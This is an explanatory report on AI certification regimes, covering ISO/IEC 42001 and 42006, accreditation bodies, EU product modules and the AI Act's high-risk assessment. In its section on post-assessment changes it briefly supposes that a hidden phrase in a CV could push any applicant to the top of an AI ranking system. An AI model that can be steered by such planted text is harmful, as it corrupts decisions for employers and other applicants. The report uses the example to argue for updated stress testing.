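# AI safety certification and conformity assessment: what current regimes require and where they fall short

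## What it means to certify an AI system

Certification and conformity assessment are formal ways of showing that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated requirements. Manufacturers and regulators used them for machinery, toys and medical devices long before anyone applied them to AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from those industries. European law now requires a conformity assessment for some AI systems, and companies also seek certificates voluntarily to reassure customers. These methods suit products that stay the same after leaving the factory, but AI systems often change because developers retrain them, and their behaviour depends on data and surroundings that also change. Much of the debate about certifying AI concerns how far a certificate can still be trusted after such changes.

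### Who assesses, and who vouches for the assessor

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), provides the shared vocabulary. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, a process, a person, a set of data or a whole organisation. A requirement is a stated need or expectation, for example in a law or a standard, and it can be detailed or general. A favourable result carries no more weight than the requirement behind it, because a system can conform fully to a requirement that is far too weak.

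Assessments differ in who performs them. In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) examines its own product. The assessment is still first-party if the provider hires a consultant but controls the consultant's work. In a second-party assessment, the assessor is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a hospital that tries out diagnostic software before buying it or a consumer group acting for buyers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

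A provider that vouches for its own product issues a declaration, while certification always comes from a third party, so the term "self-certified" contradicts itself. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, neither a declaration nor a certificate is by itself a legal guarantee.

The organisations that write standards do not issue certificates, so ISO's guidance page *Conformity assessment* directs companies that want one to an external certification body. That body is often a private firm working under contract for the company it assesses, which gives others reason to doubt its findings. Accreditation is the usual safeguard. An accreditation body examines whether the certification body is competent, impartial and consistent, and attests to this for specific activities only. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors all work for Germany's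 national accreditation body, explains that each EU member state has a single such body, a non-profit public authority that also monitors the assessors it has accredited.

Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that legal scholars have criticised the EU's AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers. The criticism has some force, because accreditation shows that an assessor can do the job properly but does not remove the assessor's interest in keeping a client.

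Accreditation bodies work from a family of standards in the ISO/IEC 17000 series, with a different one for each kind of assessor:

- ISO/IEC 17021-1 is for bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, procedures and reviews for reaching set objectives.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, which examine an object and decide whether it conforms, sometimes on professional judgement.
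- ISO/IEC 17025 is for laboratories, which measure particular characteristics by a set procedure, such as how often a face-recognition system confuses two people.

The number is worth checking on any certificate, because a firm's accreditation to audit management systems does not show that it can judge a product.

### Organisation, product or model

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and an auditor comes to certify its management system. The company has a policy on bias testing, a manager responsible for it, records of every test, and minutes of the meetings where the directors reviewed the results. The auditor finds all this in order, and the company gets its certificate. One of the test records shows that the newest release ranked women below equally qualified men. The directors discussed this, as the procedure requires, and decided to ship the release and fix the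 problem in the next one. The certificate is still accurate because the company manages its AI the way it said it would, but an applicant whom the software ranked too low can learn almost nothing about the software from it.

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, are of this organisational kind. The accreditation profession distinguishes them from product certificates. In one AI Act procedure, an outside body assesses both the provider's quality management and its technical documentation, the file that describes a system's design, data, tests and risks. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies recommended ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, for these assessors because examining the documentation goes beyond a management audit.

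A product certificate has the opposite weakness because it describes only one version of the ranking software. A customer who wants to know how the company will handle the next version would learn more from looking at its management.

Assessors can also examine the AI model inside a product. The AI Act calls a model general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and developers can build it into many different systems (current text as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The applicant-ranking software might run on such a model, bought from another firm, while a hospital supplier uses the same model to summarise patients' notes. Testing the model once would spare both companies some work, but it could not settle whether either product is good enough, because tolerance for error depends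 on the use. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) observes that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

The risk from an AI system also depends on the people around it. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a model that estimates when equipment will fail. Its direct effect is small, and the risk comes from how operators interpret the estimate, how maintenance schedules adapt to it and how false alarms affect trust. They conclude that general AI standards can prescribe methods of testing and documentation, but that each sector has to set its own pass marks.

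### The European pattern for products

The AI Act borrows its structure from EU product law. Its template is the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008), which lawmakers use when they draft rules for a particular type of product. Laws that follow it set only essential requirements and leave out technical detail wherever possible. The requirements must still be precise enough to bind manufacturers and to let someone assess a product for which no standard exists.

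Harmonised standards supply the detail. European standards organisations write them at the request of the European Commission. A manufacturer may meet the requirements in its own way, but if it follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Bisconti and Galisai describe this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider still has to comply with the law, but it can point to a shared method instead of justifying its own.

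Next comes the assessment, and if the product passes, the manufacturer puts the CE marking on it. Even where an outside body has examined the product, the marking is legally the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets every applicable requirement, not an authority's approval. The manufacturer takes full responsibility for that declaration.

The European Parliament and Council provided a set of eight assessment procedures, called modules, for lawmakers to choose from according to the risk of the product. The modules are lettered A to H, some have variants, and they range from light to stringent. Module A is self-declaration, so nobody outside the company has to examine the product before it goes on sale. The manufacturer compiles the technical documentation, including a risk analysis and test reports, and makes sure that production matches it. It then affixes the CE marking and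 writes a declaration of conformity, which it keeps with the documentation for ten years in case the authorities want to see them.

Module H1, "full quality assurance plus design examination", requires the manufacturer to use a notified body, which is an assessor designated by a member state. The manufacturer chooses the body and must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. The body audits the manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing. The audit team must visit the premises, and at least one member must have experience of assessing the technology in question. The body also examines the product's design, using the technical documentation and supporting evidence such as laboratory results. It then either issues a design examination certificate or gives detailed reasons for refusing one. After that, it audits the manufacturer periodically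 and may also make unannounced visits. The body's identification number appears beside the CE marking so that buyers can tell an outside assessor was involved.

Module H1 therefore covers both the organisation and the product, unlike the audit of the applicant-ranking company. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the AI Act's third-party procedure largely mirrors Module H1. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, however, the Act relies on the provider's self-assessment.

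### The AI Act's risk tiers

Whether an AI system needs a conformity assessment at all depends on its risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, distinguishes four levels:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and, from December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.
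- High risk: systems that can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that marks exams, sorts CVs or scores borrowers, must undergo a conformity assessment, although amendments in force since July 2026 have postponed the duties for many of them to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) sets out.
- Limited risk: since 2 August 2026 certain providers have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content, while deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must disclose deepfakes, as Kovalchuk (2026) describes in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*
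- Minimal risk: spam filters, computer games and the great majority of other applications face few rules or none, according to the German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*.

General-purpose models have separate rules. Any other system's tier depends mainly on its intended use. The applicant-ranking software is high-risk because its provider sells it to rank applicants, and an excellent score on a bias test would not move it down a tier.

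### When things change after the assessment

A point-in-time assessment examines a system or an organisation as it stood on one date. Certification bodies then repeat some of the assessment activities at intervals to keep the certificate valid, a process ISO/IEC call surveillance, and they can suspend or withdraw the certificate. But the outcome is still only whether the requirements are met, and between visits the certificate looks the same whatever the system is doing.

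Adaptive scoring means rating a system repeatedly, using new tests or operating data, so that its rating, and sometimes its permission to operate, can change. For example, the applicant-ranking software might have to agree with a panel of experienced recruiters in 95 per cent of test cases. A point-in-time assessment records that it passed in January. Under adaptive scoring, the company or someone else would run the test every month and publish the result. If the result was low enough, the company might have to take the software off the market until it had fixed the problem.

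Test results can vary by chance even when the software has not changed. If its true rate of agreement is 96 per cent and each month's test has 500 fresh cases, the measured rate will usually fall between about 94 and 98 per cent, so the software could fail in March and pass in April. Many AI systems add to this variation because they can produce different outputs from the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to define how much variation is acceptable, and want laboratories to report the variation they observe. They also warn that repeatedly running a full evaluation can be prohibitively expensive. They propose deciding in advance what a provider can monitor continuously, what needs a periodic structured test, and which changes require a formal reassessment.

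An old result can become misleading when the system changes, when its surroundings change, or when people learn of a flaw that was there all along.

The law deals most explicitly with changes to the system itself. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change after market entry that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Similarly, Module H1 requires the manufacturer to report any design modification that may affect conformity and to get additional approval for it. Such rules work because the provider normally knows what it has changed. They work less well for a company that builds on another developer's model, because that developer may update the model on its own schedule.

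The data an AI system receives can change even when its software does not. For instance, applicants may start writing their CVs with chatbots, so that the CVs reaching the ranking software no longer resemble the ones it was tested on. Engineers call this data drift. The provider has no modification to report, and it will notice the problem only if it checks how the system performs in use, which the AI Act calls post-market monitoring.

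People may also discover a flaw in a certified system after the assessment, even if neither the software nor its surroundings have changed. For example, a researcher might find that a certain phrase, hidden in a CV, lifts any applicant to the top of the list. The assessor may have run every test known at the time. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require providers to update their stress tests periodically as new methods of attack appear. Under module H1 of EU product law, the outside assessor, called a notified body, must already follow the generally acknowledged state of the art, decide whether new developments cast doubt on a design it has approved, and inform the manufacturer if they call for further investigation. Under module A, the manufacturer declares its own product safe without a notified body, so no outside assessor has a duty to alert it to such developments.

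## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC published in December 2023, is the first international standard for how organisations manage AI. Organisations adopt it voluntarily and can then seek a certificate. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, sell or use AI, so a hospital that buys all its software is as eligible as the software's developer. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) is an identical national edition.

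ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions with ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for information security. A company can therefore run all three as one system, and an auditor can examine them together.

### What the organisation has to do

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation first works out its context (clause 4): what its AI systems are for, whether it acts as their developer, provider or user, which laws apply, and whose needs it will take into account. It also decides which parts of its business the management system will cover and documents this scope. The company from the earlier example, which sells software for ranking job applicants, might include that product and leave out a chatbot it is still developing.

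Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and continually improving the management system. Management must also make someone responsible for conformity with the standard and for reporting back on how the system performs.

Clause 6, on planning, contains the rules on risk. It also requires the organisation to set objectives for its AI, which must be measurable "if practicable", and to decide for each one who is responsible, when the work will be finished and how to evaluate the result. Clause 7, on support, covers resources, staff competence and record-keeping. The organisation needs evidence that the people whose work affects its AI are competent, and it must control versions of its documents.

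Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans. The organisation must apply its chosen safeguards, monitor whether they work and control what it buys from suppliers. It must also control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. Clause 9 requires it to evaluate its performance through measurement, internal audits and reviews by top management. Under clause 10, on improvement, an organisation that finds it has broken a requirement must correct the problem, consider whether to remove the cause, look for similar cases elsewhere and check that the correction worked.

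These clauses contain hardly any numbers. For example, an organisation must audit itself "at planned intervals", which it chooses. It must also decide what to monitor and measure, how and when, and then do so.

### How the organisation assesses risk

Organisations have the same freedom when they assess risk. Bureau of Indian Standards gives the standard's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. It also notes that each organisation should first adopt a view of risk suited to its own context. The organisation must then set criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks. The standard sets no risk levels or pass marks and has no list of high-risk uses. The applicant-ranking software is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but under ISO/IEC 42001 the company could rate it as a moderate risk if that rating followed from its own criteria and analysis.

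Schellman, a firm that audits companies against the standard, divides the work on risk into an AI risk assessment, an AI impact assessment and AI risk treatment.

In the risk assessment, the organisation identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. It estimates the consequences of each risk for itself, individuals and societies and, where applicable, a realistic likelihood. It uses these estimates to determine a level for each risk, compares the levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. It must design the process so that repeated assessments can give consistent and comparable results.

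ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI system impact assessment, in which the organisation determines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. Without it, a company that looked only at its own objectives could miss harm to people who are not its customers. The guidance in Annex B suggests considering effects on people's legal position, life opportunities, well-being and human rights, and paying attention to groups such as children and workers. The organisation must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment, but it does not have to publish them.

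Risk treatment means deciding what to do about the risks. The organisation chooses the safeguards it needs, which the standard calls controls, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A to make sure that it has not overlooked any. That list contains 38 controls under ten objectives:

| Part of Annex A | Controls | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| Policies (A.2) | 3 | Writes an AI policy, aligns it with other policies and reviews it |
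| Internal organisation (A.3) | 2 | Assigns roles and sets up a way to report concerns |
| Resources (A.4) | 5 | Records the data, tools, computing resources and skills it relies on |
| Impact assessment (A.5) | 4 | Assesses effects on people and societies and keeps the results |
| Development guidance (A.6.1) | 2 | Sets objectives and processes for responsible design |
| System life cycle (A.6.2) | 7 | Specifies, documents, tests, deploys, monitors and logs its systems |
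| Data (A.7) | 5 | Manages how it acquires, checks, traces and prepares data |
| Information for others (A.8) | 4 | Informs users, takes reports of harm and plans how to communicate incidents |
| Use of AI (A.9) | 3 | Sets rules and objectives for use and keeps to the intended purpose |
| Suppliers and customers (A.10) | 3 | Divides responsibilities and checks what suppliers provide |

Most of the controls require the organisation to define or document something. The control on testing, for example, requires it to define its tests and specify criteria for using them, but sets no maximum error rate. Annex B gives more detailed guidance, such as considering how well people or older software did the same job before AI. An organisation can depart from this guidance without recording a reason.

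ISO/IEC 42001 is similarly general about security. Annex B names several attacks on AI, such as corrupting the training data or copying the model, without prescribing a defence. HITRUST's *What about ISO 42001* describes this as intentional, because the standard has to cover many risks besides security and companies can combine it with more prescriptive schemes. HITRUST sells one of those schemes, but its description fits the standard's introduction, which says the document avoids specific guidance on management processes.

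The organisation does not have to use all 38 controls, and it can add its own. It writes a statement of applicability that lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for each inclusion or exclusion. It can leave a control out, for example, because the risk assessment showed no need for it. A designated manager then approves the treatment plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

### A worked example

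Suppose that the applicant-ranking company's impact assessment identifies biased ranking as a threat to women's job prospects. The company has to decide how much bias is too much. It takes 2,000 CVs and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. It then counts how many of each the software shortlists, and requires the women's copies to be shortlisted at least 90 per cent as often as the men's. The standard would also have allowed it to choose 80 per cent, or a different test.

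The company selects controls from Annex A, including those on testing, deployment, monitoring, data quality and reports of harm. It adds its own control, which requires running the CV test before every release. It leaves out the three controls on using AI because its customers, not its staff, operate the software. It records all of this in the statement of applicability.

Release 6 shortlists 500 of the men's copies and 460 of the women's, which is 92 per cent as many, so it passes. Release 7 shortlists 500 and 430, or 86 per cent, and fails. But a large customer is waiting for a feature in release 7. Annex B recommends that an AI policy include a process for handling exceptions. Under the company's process, the head of product may approve a failing release for three months if they first record the reasons and a plan for fixing it. The head of product does so, and release 7 goes out.

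As in the earlier example, the auditor finds the records for release 7 in order and accepts the release, despite its measured bias against women. The auditor also finds that a small update, release 6.1, went out without the CV test. The company had committed itself to testing every release, so the auditor records a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), even though the update may have been harmless.

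The auditor has some grounds for questioning release 7. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation board for certification bodies, reproduces the rules for these audits. They require the auditor to determine whether the management system is effective and whether the organisation has achieved its objectives for the system. If fairness is among those objectives and the company keeps granting exceptions, the auditor could conclude that the system is not working. The law also limits the company, since its policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, but the same rules state that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

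### From application to recertification

A company applying for certification states the scope it wants and discloses whether a consultant helped build its management system, and if so, who. The certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, which limits the company's ability to certify only its best-run department. The company must also declare before the audit whether it will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body decides that it cannot audit adequately without the material, the two sides must arrange access before the audit can take place. Otherwise, the audit goes ahead without the material.

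Stage 1 of the audit is mainly a document review. The auditors study the design of the management system, including the AI policy and the risk assessment, and judge whether the company is ready for a full audit. They write a report listing anything likely to count as a nonconformity in stage 2, and the company can fix these problems before then.

In stage 2 the auditors check whether the company does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch processes and read records, taking samples because they cannot look at everything. They must tell the company at the closing meeting that sampling leaves some uncertainty. When they find a nonconformity, they record the requirement that was not met and the evidence, but must not suggest the cause or the solution, since that would be a form of consulting.

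People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. Before it is granted, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity. If the body has not verified this within six months after stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough.

A certificate normally lasts three years. LRQA's *Certificate of Approval* (2025), for example, runs from 19 September 2025 to 18 September 2028. The certification body must carry out a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year except recertification years, with the first within 12 months of the original certification decision. These audits need not cover the whole management system, but they do review internal audits, complaints, earlier nonconformities and any changes. If the lead auditor reaches a positive conclusion,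 the certificate can remain valid without a separate decision. In the third year, a recertification audit covers the whole system.

Between audits, the company must tell the certification body without delay about anything that may affect whether the management system still meets the standard. The listed examples are changes to ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major processes. The list doesn't mention new versions of an AI model, but it is open-ended, and a sufficiently disruptive release could qualify. The certification body can also audit at short notice to investigate a complaint or a change.

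If a company seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow audits as often as required, the certification body must suspend its certificate. A suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the company has not resolved the problem by the deadline, the body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope to exclude the failing part.

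Anyone may ask a certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, but the body generally has to keep its findings confidential, so outsiders learn little. A prospective customer would learn more by asking the certified company for its statement of applicability and the risk criteria behind it.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for auditing management systems, dates from 2015 and applies to fields as different as food safety and energy use. In July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) supplemented it with rules specifically for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. There was some need for it. National Technology News' *BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers* reports that the British Standards Institution (BSI) considers qualified auditors to be in short supply. BSI also pointed out that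 many of the hundreds of British firms offering AI assurance develop AI themselves, which casts doubt on their independence. BSI is not neutral either, because it sells certification in competition with some of those firms.

The new standard raises the requirements for auditors. According to NABCB, each one needs:

- professional education or training equivalent to a university education;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, plus at least one year related to AI;
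- 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits;
- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the past five years.

One year of AI-related work is little preparation for judging whether a company has chosen sensible tests for a language model. To partly compensate, the standard lets the audit team divide technical knowledge of the client's systems among its members, though every auditor must know about AI in general. The team must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. Lead auditors need training under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. However, information security audits can count in place of AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication, so some of today's lead auditors may have little experience of auditing AI.

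Clients pay for audit time, so a certification body could attract business by offering short audits. ISO/IEC 17021-1 leaves each body to write its own procedure for calculating the time. ISO/IEC 42006 adds a normative (binding) annex on the calculation. A body may divide the resulting time among its auditors but may not reduce the total, and it must schedule extra time when it needs to evaluate a company's corrections.

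ISO/IEC 42006 is also stricter on consulting than ISO/IEC 17021-1, which already prohibits certification bodies from offering advice on management systems. A body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or act as their external data protection officer. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". Its staff may still teach public courses if they keep to generic information. These rules remove one conflict of interest, but another remains because the client chooses and pays its auditor.

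### Accreditation and uptake

Reports disagree about when the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited BSI to issue these certificates. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025. Other publications date the accreditation to January 2026, apparently because of a UKAS notice about the same decision, which BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) carried on 27 January.

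BSI was the first body that UKAS accredited for this standard. This cannot have been the world's first accreditation for certifying AI management systems, as BMTA also calls it, because BSI said in its November announcement that it already held one from the Dutch accreditation body. BSI was also describing itself as accredited in late 2024, a month after certifying its first client, KPMG Australia.

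In autumn 2025, seven certification bodies were near the end of a UKAS pilot programme and 12 more were working on applications. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for TÜV UK listed ISO/IEC 42001 by June 2026, and UKAS listed it for LRQA by November. BSI (2026) reported that the US accreditation body ANAB accredited it in March 2026. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* both include ISO/IEC 42006 among the standards for accreditation.

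No official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exists. ISO's 2024 annual survey covers 16 other standards but not this one, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). NovelVista's *$440M Market Growth, the Rise of ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) cites industry estimates of roughly 350 certified organisations worldwide in mid-2026. NovelVista sells training in the standard and does not explain how the estimates were made, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. For comparison, the ISO survey counted 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard.

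Far more organisations seem to be interested in ISO/IEC 42001 than are certified to it. In BSI's own research, 26 per cent of organisations reported taking steps to align with the standard, which can mean anything from reading it to preparing for an audit.

Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, lists Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic among the certified organisations. The list does not show which of each company's activities the auditors examined. The certificate that AWS announced in November 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use AI models, Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant, and two tools that extract text from documents and transcribe speech. AWS reported no findings from its first surveillance audit a year later, but that result does not apply to AI services outside the certificate's scope. For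 a laboratory such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the main question is whether the scope includes the training and testing of new models or only the products that customers use.

European standards bodies have also adopted the text, and SIST (2026) has issued the Slovenian edition. This adoption does not give certified companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A separate European standard, EN 18286, is meant to provide that presumption for the quality management the Act requires.

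### Can a certified company release an unsafe system?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not the quality of its AI products. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A certified company may not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the auditors approved one. CEPA notes that certification does not guarantee that ChatGPT will be accurate, that Claude is safe from misuse or that Gemini is free from bias. LRQA accepts no liability for losses from relying on its certificate, except to people who have a contract with it for the information.

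The people who sell and promote certification sometimes overstate what it does. In the UKAS notice, BSI's Manuela Gazzard describes the accreditation as part of a commitment "to ensuring that AI systems are developed and used ethically and safely", but an audit of a management system cannot ensure that. A hurried buyer who reads such statements could easily mistake the certificate for a safety mark, and Bologa believes that ISO/IEC 42001 is already becoming AI's first global trust mark.

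Defenders of the standard reply that testing the product would not solve the problem, because the product keeps changing. NovelVista notes that models, data, uses and suppliers can all change, and presents a management system as a way to handle these changes continuously. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that rigid regimes like the AI Act struggle to keep up with the technology, whereas standards gave his company a structure for managing AI risks.

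ISO/IEC 42001 partly supports them. The ranking company's management system applied to every release, whereas a product test covers only one. An organisation must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes "are proposed or occur", including unplanned ones such as data drift. Annex B recommends monitoring for drift, and the supplier controls are relevant when another company updates a model the product depends on.

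However, the standard does not define a "significant" change, so the organisation decides which changes count. The wording for impact assessments is also narrower. They are due at planned intervals and when significant changes are "proposed to occur", which does not obviously include drift. More fundamentally, a management system can make a company look at a change without making it act on what it finds, as happened with release 7.

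Neither Voica nor NovelVista offers evidence that certified companies release fewer harmful systems than other companies. Such evidence would be hard to collect, since careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. Their argument supports having a management system in addition to product tests better than it supports relying on the certificate alone, especially when a company releases software often. If the applicant-ranking company retrained its model every month, it could release a dozen versions between surveillance audits, and auditors working from samples might look at the records of only two or three.

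## The EU AI Act: assessing stand-alone high-risk systems

ISO/IEC 42001 covers only management, but the EU's AI Act also sets requirements for high-risk AI systems themselves. Before selling such a system, the provider must establish that it meets those requirements. For most stand-alone systems, meaning software used in its own right, such as a tool for screening CVs, the provider makes that judgement alone. For AI inside a regulated product such as a medical device, Article 43(3) requires the manufacturer to follow that product's own assessment procedure.

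No provider has to do this yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(2), a stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

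1. Biometrics: identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive characteristics or inferring their emotions.
2. Critical infrastructure: safety components for road traffic, digital networks and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
3. Education: deciding admissions, marking work and watching for cheating in exams.
4. Employment: recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers.
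5. Essential services: deciding on public benefits, scoring borrowers, pricing life and health insurance and ranking emergency calls.
6. Law enforcement: for example, lie detection, judging evidence and predicting reoffending.
7. Migration: for example, assessing the risk a traveller poses or examining asylum claims.
8. Justice and democracy: helping judges to apply the law, or influencing how people vote.

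The list's biometric entry excludes software that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, and its credit entry excludes software that detects financial fraud.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company that advertises its software as a way to rank applicants could not avoid the rules by putting a disclaimer in the manual. The rules would apply even if no one had yet used the software that way.

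The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) notes that the draft includes examples of systems inside and outside each Annex III category. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

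The draft closes some loopholes. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that involving a person does not change a system's classification, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Splitting a product into parts does not avoid the classification either. If one program extracts skills from CVs, another scores them and a third sorts the scores, the Commission would treat the three as a single system when their joint output materially influences a decision. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose.

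The Commission can add uses to Annex III only if they fall within its eight areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. It must consider, among other things, reports of past harm, whether people can realistically opt out and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. It can also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks. These powers let the Commission update the list in light of experience, but they apply to categories of use, not individual systems.

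### The exemption that providers apply to themselves

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
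- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A program that checks whether a teacher's marks were unusually harsh might qualify.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the documents that an official will read.

A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about people, such as their performance at work.

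Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before selling the system, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. The entry shows which condition the provider relies on, for example that the software is "preparatory". The original Act also required a short summary of the grounds, but the European Union deleted that requirement in 2026 to reduce costs, so the public will not see why the provider believes the condition applies.

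If a national market surveillance authority, which polices products already on sale, suspects that a provider has wrongly claimed the exemption, it must evaluate the system. It can then order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements or face fines. This is a reasonable safeguard if the authority has enough staff to investigate, but the database entry now contains less information to help it choose which systems to examine.

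### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 concern the system, and Article 17 concerns the organisation behind it. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke compiled, they require the following:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life and reduces them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the system before release, using metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand.
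- **Data (Article 10).** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases in the data and address them.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** The provider writes the file before the system goes on sale and keeps it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.
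- **Record-keeping (Article 12).** The system must automatically log events that help people to identify risks, monitor its operation and notice substantial modifications.
- **Information for deployers (Article 13).** The instructions must explain what the system is for, how accurate it is, what could go wrong and how to interpret its output.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design should also help them to remain aware of the temptation to trust it too much.
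- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of each and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions.
- **Quality management (Article 17).** The provider needs written procedures for design, testing, data, modifications, monitoring and incidents, and must set out who is responsible for what.

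The Act therefore covers both the organisation and its product. But like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets no maximum error rate or minimum fairness score. European standards are supposed to make words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" more precise, but they are late.

### Internal control: the provider's own check

Annex VI describes internal control in about a hundred words. The provider carries out three checks:

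1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets Articles 9 to 15.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its plans for monitoring the system in use, match the documentation.

The last check is useful because a file can describe a careful process that nobody followed. Annex VI itself requires no testing. The provider must test the system under Article 9 and include the signed test reports in the technical documentation, which it then reviews as its own assessor. Annex VI does not prohibit the engineers who built the system from assessing it.

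### Assessment by a notified body

Annex VII brings in an outside assessor, the notified body. The steps, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* sets them out, are as follows:

1. **Approving the quality management system.** The provider submits its procedures and a list of the AI systems they cover. The notified body decides whether they satisfy Article 17 and gives its reasons. The provider must later report any intended change to the procedures or to the list.
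2. **Examining the technical documentation.** The provider makes a separate application for each AI system. Where relevant, the notified body gets full access to the data used for training and testing, if necessary through a remote connection.
3. **Testing.** The notified body can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
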